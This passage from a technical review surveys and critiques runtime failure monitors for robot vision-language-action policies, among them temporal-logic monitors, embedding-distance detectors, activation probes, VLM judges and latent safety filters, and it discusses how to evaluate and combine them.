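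Both calibration methods can produce a threshold that accepts nearly every frame. With only ten calibration episodes, one unusual frame after a release can raise the conformal threshold above nearly all the other distances. The F1-optimal method isn't vulnerable to single frames in this way, but if the distances of true and false frames overlap completely, accepting everything often gives the best F1. An engineer can detect the problem before the robot runs by checking what share of the calibration frames the predicate accepts.

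The "holding" monitor had no better F1 than a monitor that always reported "holding". The arm was holding something in roughly 55% of frames, so the constant monitor would have had an F1 of about 0.71, although its agreement would have been only 55%, compared with 70% for the actual monitor. These results are far below the mean of 0.813 for the five episodes with several phases. The most likely reason is that the thresholds and reference images were applied to other recordings, although the camera and the choice of predicates may also have contributed.

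Despite this, the paper reports that the monitor identified the correct order in all fifteen episodes. The requirement was that the arm holds the object at some step and has released it at some later step. If "released" is true in every frame, the requirement is met as soon as "holding" has been true once before the last frame. Suppose an arm picks up a cup and never lets go:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
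|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really holding | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Really released | no | no | no | no | no |
| Monitor: "holding" | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Monitor: "released" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The monitor reports a completed grasp and release at step 4, although the cup is still in the gripper. The fifteen test episodes could not reveal this error because the team selected only episodes with a grasp followed by a release. The perfect score for order is therefore almost no evidence that the monitor can recognise the order of events.

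The labels also limit what this test can show, because they come from the gripper's sensor. A frame counts as "holding" if the sensor reading is above 0.5, and as "released" if the reading is below 0.15 after an earlier hold. A state-based monitor could read the same sensor and be right in every frame by definition. ETL is more useful for conditions without a sensor, such as which object the gripper holds or where the arm put it. The team labelled the videos by hand where the gripper's position was not enough, and those labels are the more relevant test.

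### Tests that would say more

The most important missing evidence is how well safety monitors detect runs that violate a temporal formula, which is their purpose. The tests of order on real recordings used runs where the events happened in the right order, or mostly so. Failed runs are not hard to find, since Guo and colleagues count about 19,000 failed recordings in DROID. A useful evaluation would report separately the share of violating runs that the monitor missed and the share of successful runs in which it raised an alarm. If a monitor detects the violation in all of 29 independent violating runs, we can be 95% confident that it misses at most 10% of such runs.

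DROID contains 564 scenes, so a test could hold some out from both encoder training and the choice of reference images and thresholds. The engineer would still need reference images that suit the new scenes, and the test would show how many are needed. The test runs should come from a robot controlled by a learned policy, because demonstrations contain few of the mistakes that a policy makes.

Frame-by-frame scores also do not show how late an alarm comes. The simulated car takes 20 frames to drive straight through the middle of the obstacle zone. A recall of about 0.94 could mean that the monitor misses the first frame of every crossing and raises the alarm 5 cm late. It could also mean that the monitor detects 15 crossings immediately and misses the sixteenth entirely. Measuring the delay between each real event and its alarm would distinguish the two cases.

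False alarms are easier to judge from an hourly rate than from precision. About 3% of the car's frames were wrongly marked as near the obstacle. At 20 frames per second, that is about 2,200 frames in an hour of driving. If they come in groups of ten, the monitor raises about 220 false alarms an hour, which no operator would tolerate. But if nearly all occur just before the car enters the zone, they are early warnings and do little harm. An engineer can't tell from precision or F1 which is the case.

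ETL also needs a stronger baseline. The paper argues that detectors are resource-intensive and brittle, but it does not compare ETL with a monitor that evaluates the same formulas over a good detector's output. Another good baseline would be a small classifier trained on the same embeddings and the same labelled frames that set the ETL threshold. If the classifier did much better than ETL, that would mean the embedding contains the needed information but distance to a reference image is a poor way to use it. *FailBench* (2026) tests how reliably vision-language models judge a robot's success, which could help in choosing one as a further baseline. *ReAP* compares itself with RoboMeter, a model trained on a large collection of robot recordings, partly because RoboMeter responds quickly.

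Even a monitor that does well on all these tests may not be worth acting on. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors of vision-language-action models together with the responses their alarms trigger, using 1,562 episodes and 128,340 branches that show how an episode continues under a different response. Some monitors with good detection and timing scores did more harm than good once the evaluation accounted for false alarms, the rarity of failures and the downsides of intervening. Whether a failure could still be prevented also depended on the intervention. For example, an ETL monitor that detects a slipping cup half a second before it falls is useful to an arm that can tighten its grip in that time, but not to one that can only call an operator.

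## Embedding monitors that work without a written specification

An engineer can only write a formula for a failure that someone has thought of. Another kind of monitor learns from recorded runs and raises an alarm when the current run stops looking like a success. At each step it computes a *failure score* from an embedding of the camera image or from the policy's internal activations, and compares it with a threshold. In the cup task, if the gripper always held a cup on its way to the tray in successful runs, an empty gripper on that path should get a high score, even though the monitor has no predicate for "holding" or "on the tray".

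### Distance from successful runs

One of the simplest methods, PCA-kmeans, clusters the embeddings of successful runs and scores a new embedding by its distance from those clusters. Before clustering, it uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the directions in which the embeddings of successful runs vary most.

A straight-line distance ignores how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 in successful runs. A deviation of 1 is ordinary for the first but unusual for the second. Here, the *Mahalanobis distance* divides each deviation by the feature's standard deviation, which gives 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second.

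FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues presented in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), includes a more flexible score called logpZO. A network learns to map the embeddings of successful runs to standard normal noise. An embedding from a similar run then maps to typical noise, while an unfamiliar one tends to land far from zero, so the squared length of the result can serve as the score.

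FAIL-Detect needs no failed runs, even to calibrate its threshold. The threshold changes during the task because scores rise and fall even in successful runs. This conformal threshold limits the share of successful runs with a false alarm, whereas ETL's threshold limits missed true frames. FAIL-Detect's threshold does not limit missed failures.

### Unfamiliar runs often succeed

Distance from past successes measures how unusual a situation is, but robots often succeed in unusual situations. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, 1,400 times in simulation after changing the background, camera, lighting, instruction or some other condition. The robot still succeeded in 751 runs, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every changed scene would have given a false alarm in 54% of runs. The team's classifier recognised 85% of the changed scenes from the first image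 and the instruction. To predict which runs would fail, the team added features of the robot's movements and of OpenVLA's activations during the run.

After 60 actions, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.85. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance.

New tasks also look unfamiliar. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several monitors on OpenVLA with LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, and left some of the tasks out of training. They report *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. Random guessing would again score 50%.

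| Score | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 67% | 51% |
| logpZO | 66% | 55% |
| PCA-kmeans | 53% | 49% |

The team had even given these methods examples of failed runs, which they do not normally need. Results on a real arm were less discouraging. On new kitchen tasks with the VLA π0.5, logpZO reached 84%, but PCA-kmeans reached only 57%.

### Checking whether successive plans agree

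*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines an embedding distance with a signal from the robot's planned actions. The first is a Mahalanobis distance on the features just before the VLA's last layer. A VLA usually plans a series of actions, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap.

Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 11 and 12 cm over the next three steps, and the new plan puts it at 10, 9 and 8 cm. The average difference is 2 cm. Dividing by the range of the new plan, also 2 cm, gives an inconsistency of 1. If the new plan were 10, 11.1 and 12.2 cm, the inconsistency would be about 0.05. A robot may have good reason to change its plan once, so the monitor smooths the score over time, giving each new value a weight of one tenth.

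VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either plan inconsistency or embedding distance crosses its threshold. The team tested it on six real tasks with two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, using about 80 runs for each combination of task and VLA. Across the twelve combinations, the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) averaged 0.89 for plan inconsistency alone, 0.82 for embedding distance alone and 0.86 for both together.

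Combining embedding distance with plan inconsistency was less accurate on average than using plan inconsistency alone, although the paper presents the combination as more dependable. Embedding distance helps detect failures in which the robot keeps repeating the same useless attempt and its plans agree perfectly. On a task with a drawer, adding it raised X-VLA's score from 0.83 to 0.91. It also tends to detect failures earlier because it needs no smoothing. Running both checks made the VLAs only 1 to 2% slower, while the rival methods sampled 32 plans at every step and were too slow to run in real time.

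### Probes on the policy's activations

If failed runs are available, a monitor can learn from them directly. SAFE (Gu, Ju et al., 2025) trains a small network, called a *probe*, to compute a failure score from a VLA's internal activations. The VLA computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure. If an arm carries a cup correctly for 80 steps and then drops it, those 80 steps get the same label as the drop. Nearly identical steps in successful runs get the opposite label, so the probe learns from contradictory examples.

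Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, reduce this problem with a small amount of hand labelling. They first train the probe on approximate labels computed from properties of the planned actions, such as their size and how much successive plans disagree. They then take the 15% of runs in which the probe is least certain and mark by hand when each failure begins. With π0, the predecessor of π0.5, the approximate labels alone gave an AUROC of 0.31 on new tasks, so the probe tended to give failing moments lower scores than normal ones. Hand-labelling randomly chosen runs raised the AUROC to 0.78, and hand-labelling the least certain runs raised it to 0.91.

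Park and colleagues avoid hand labels by changing the training objective. For each pair of a failed and a successful run, they penalise the probe by

$$\max\big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the score at step $t$ and $m$ is the desired gap. If the highest score is 0.8 in the failed run and 0.3 in the successful run, and $m=1$, the penalty is 0.5. Training therefore raises the peak of the failed run and lowers that of the successful run, without treating the first 80 steps as failures. A second penalty treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure and pushes later scores above earlier ones.

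The table compares both methods with SAFE-MLP, the version of SAFE that scores each step with a simple feedforward network. The comparison uses new LIBERO-10 tasks.

| Method and measure | Policy | SAFE-MLP | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailureSpot, AUROC for single moments | π0 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| | π0-FAST | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| | OpenVLA | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Hide-and-Seek, balanced accuracy for runs | π0 | 80% | 89% |
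| | OpenVLA | 78% | 83% |

FailureSpot did not improve on SAFE for new tasks with OpenVLA. One likely reason is that OpenVLA plans one action at a time, so it has no overlapping plans to compare. SAFE performed very differently in the two papers, so their results are hard to compare. Ma and colleagues, who trained on three tasks, measured an AUROC of only 0.55 for SAFE on whole runs of new tasks with OpenVLA.

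### Raising the alarm before the failure

An alarm raised after the cup has fallen is useful for an audit but can't prevent the fall. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore train their probe, VLA-TuG, only on the part of a failed run before the failure. They measure the share of failures that the probe detects by the time the failure begins, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. The first three rows are simulated tests with GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA. SAFE-LSTM is a version of SAFE with a memory of earlier steps.

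| Test | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 40.4% | 42.3% | 40.2% |
| New combinations of familiar elements | 41.2% | 46.2% | 47.0% |
| New skills | 30.1% | 23.5% | 39.0% |
| New tasks on a real robot | 25.1% | 20.2% | 25.8% |

VLA-TuG's reported gain of "up to 30%" is its relative improvement over SAFE-LSTM on new skills, or about 9 percentage points. A monitor that decided at random at the start of each run whether to raise an alarm would score 20%. VLA-TuG is clearly better than that in simulation, but only slightly better on the real robot.

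VLA-TuG's more distinctive contribution is its calibration, which looks for a threshold that limits false alarms and guarantees a minimum rate of early detection. If the calibration data do not support both limits, it returns no threshold. Across 14 different divisions of the simulated tasks, it returned no threshold in 4 to 7, depending on the limits requested. When it did return one, both limits held on tasks seen in training. On new tasks, where no guarantee applies, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for earlier calibration methods.

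This comparison favours VLA-TuG because its score leaves out the divisions for which it gave no threshold, while an earlier method that gave a threshold for every division is scored on all of them. The 86% is probably six out of seven. Six out of all 14 divisions would be 43%, still about twice the best figure for the earlier methods.

Limiting both kinds of error also makes it possible to calculate how far to trust an alarm. If a share $p$ of runs fail, the probe detects at least a share $\beta$ of failures, and it raises false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of successful runs, then

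$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})\ \ge\ \frac{p\,\beta}{p\,\beta+(1-p)\,\alpha}$$

With $p=0.3$, $\beta=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.2$, at least 56% of alarms are real. If the policy improves until only 5% of runs fail, the bound falls to 14% although the monitor is no worse. An engineer who improves the policy may therefore also need to set a stricter threshold, or operators will start to ignore the alarms.

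VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp or a failed placement. On new simulated tasks, the right kind was among its top three guesses up to 44% more often than for a baseline that always names the most common kinds. On new real tasks, its first guess was only 8% better than the baseline. In one simulated demonstration, the alarm came before the arm dropped a bowl into the wrong compartment of a drainer, and a correction allowed the run to succeed. The team did not measure how often such corrections work.

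### Falling behind schedule

Probes can also estimate how much of the task remains, which requires only successful runs. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, label each moment of a successful run with the fraction of time left, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They then fit a linear function that predicts this fraction from π0.5's activations. If $\hat\zeta_t$ is the prediction at step $t$ and successful runs last $\mu$ steps on average, the failure score is

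$$s_t=\hat\zeta_t-\Big(1-\frac{t}{\mu}\Big)$$

Suppose successful runs take 100 steps on average, so 40% of the task should remain at step 60. If the probe estimates that 75% remains, because the arm is still trying to grasp the cup, the score is the difference, 0.35. This exceeds a threshold of 0.2, so the monitor raises an alarm.

The team tested the probe on 600 simulated runs of six tasks from the VLABench benchmark. They compared it with SAFE and with Robometer, a vision-language model with four billion parameters that estimates progress from video. Each detection column shows the share of failures detected by that column's point in the run, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

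| Monitor | AUROC for runs | Detected by halfway | Detected by the end | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.91 | 19% | 64% | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.93 | 8% | 77% | 0.12 ms |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.92 | 37% | 72% | 0.18 ms |
| Robometer, as released | 0.78 | 8% | 33% | 550 ms |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.92 | 34% | 72% | 550 ms |

The paper describes the probe as 5 to 20,000 times faster than a monitor based on an external foundation model. The 20,000-fold figure is from the comparison with Robometer, and the 5-fold figure matches the comparison with SAFE-MLP, which is itself a small probe.

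The best evidence for progress probes comes from new tasks. On these, the probe's AUROC was 0.90, almost the same as on all tasks together. The AUROC of logpZO, which also needs no failed runs, fell from 0.90 to 0.63. Embeddings apparently represent progress similarly across tasks, but the typical embeddings of one task are a poor standard for judging another.

Results on a real arm, with 20 runs for each of six tasks, were less consistent. The paper gives an average AUROC for single moments of 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for logpZO, but the plain averages of the six task scores are 0.72 and 0.76, which puts logpZO ahead. The probe's worst task was pouring coffee beans without spilling any, with an AUROC of 0.26. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much. The task also suits this kind of monitor badly because spilling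 a few beans does not delay the pour. Yet the score rose to 0.84 when they left the task out of training, so the figures for individual tasks may be unreliable.

The schedule can also make correct behaviour look like a failure. If someone blocks the arm's path for a few seconds and the arm correctly waits, the score rises just as it does when the arm is stuck.

### Asking a vision-language model whether the run is failing

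Robometer's scores depended heavily on fine-tuning with successful and failed runs of the same tasks. Park and colleagues tested a general VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, by repeatedly asking it whether the robot was failing. It reached 71% balanced accuracy on LIBERO-10 with OpenVLA, compared with 84% for their probe. The comparison put the VLM at a disadvantage because a single "failure" answer counted as an alarm for the whole run, so one wrong answer was enough to misclassify a successful run, whereas the probe's threshold was calibrated on successful runs.

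Speed is a bigger obstacle. Each answer took 2.3 seconds, compared with about a millisecond for the probe, and a cup takes only about 0.4 seconds to fall 75 cm to the floor.

A VLM can still catch mistakes that the other monitors miss. If a robot is told to pick up the blue cup but picks up the red one, its features may look familiar and its plans may agree with each other. Seligmann and colleagues name ignored instructions as a weakness of VLA-FAIL and suggest adding a VLM to detect them.

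### Predicting and overriding unsafe actions

The monitors described so far evaluate either the run up to the present or the robot's latest plan. *ReAP* also predicts the embedding that would follow from the planned actions, and scores both the current and predicted embeddings with the same failure detector. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, its first alarm in failed runs came after 33% of the run on average, compared with 64% for SAFE-MLP, counting missed failures as 100%. But ReAP only raises an alarm, so something else has to choose a better action.

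A *latent safety filter* chooses one itself. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) introduced the method in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, for hazards that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to define by hand, such as spilling the contents of a bag. It has three learned parts. A classifier gives each embedding $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the situation is unsafe. A world model $f$ predicts the next embedding after an action $a$. The third part estimates the worst margin that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

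$$V(z)=\min\Big(\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose an arm is carrying an open bag upright, with a margin of 0.5, and the policy proposes swinging it quickly to the side. The world model predicts that this will tilt the bag. Nothing will have spilled yet, so the margin is still positive, at 0.3, but every possible next action leads to a spill with a margin of −0.2. The value of the tilted state is therefore −0.2, and the filter rejects the swing. Moving slowly leads to a state with value 0.4, so the filter makes the arm move slowly instead.

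The filter applies the Simplex architecture's distinction between admissible and recoverable states to embeddings. The tilted bag is admissible but not recoverable. The rover's braking distance came from a formula, but every part of the filter is learned. If the world model wrongly predicts that a tilted bag will right itself, the filter allows the swing.

The original filter uses a fixed definition of what is unsafe. *AnySafe* instead bases the margin on similarity to a hazard image, which a user can change while the robot is in use. Its filter needs no retraining when the image changes because it was trained on many possible hazard images.

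*AnySafe* resembles ETL's formula for avoiding a hazard, but adds a prediction and a replacement action. It handles only requirements to stay away from something, so it cannot express, for example, that the arm must hold the cup *until* it reaches the tray.

### Runs that succeed by a forbidden route

Suppose the arm must put a full cup on the tray without carrying it over a laptop. In the recorded runs, the arm takes the shortest path, which crosses the laptop, and the cup usually arrives safely. If the labels record only whether the cup reached the tray, these runs count as successes. A distance-based monitor then treats the forbidden path as familiar, and a probe like SAFE learns to give it a low failure score. A progress monitor may rate the arm as ahead of schedule, which never triggers an alarm. A monitor for $G\,\neg\textit{overLaptop}$ detects the violation in the first frame that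 shows it, if its predicate is correct.

An engineer could label those runs as failures and retrain the probe, but each new rule would need new labels, and an alarm would still not identify which rule was broken. VLA-TuG, for example, can predict "failed placement", but not that the cup is about to end up on the wrong tray. With a formula, the engineer adds one requirement and the monitor reports violations of it separately.

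A specification-based monitor can miss failures that its formulas don't cover. If a robot arm pushes a tray off the table and no formula mentions the tray's position, the monitor may not raise an alarm, while a learned monitor has a good chance of detecting that the scene looks wrong.

Combining the two kinds of monitor therefore makes sense, but their alarms should have different consequences. An embedding alarm is often early and often false, so a suitable response is to slow down and check. A violated safety formula is a better reason to stop. The engineer can also treat the embedding alarm as a predicate and write a requirement about the response:

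$$G\,(\textit{alarm}\Rightarrow F_{[0,2]}\,\textit{slow})$$

This requires the arm to slow down within two seconds of every alarm. The monitor can check it from the arm's measured speed, whether or not the alarm was justified.

If the system raises an alarm whenever either monitor does, it will raise more false alarms. A VLM can check the embedding monitor's alarms before an operator sees them. At 2.3 seconds per answer, checking all 300 frames of a run would take more than 11 minutes, but checking three alarms takes about seven seconds. The system should still check the formula in every frame, because the embedding monitor may never flag the cup's path over the laptop.
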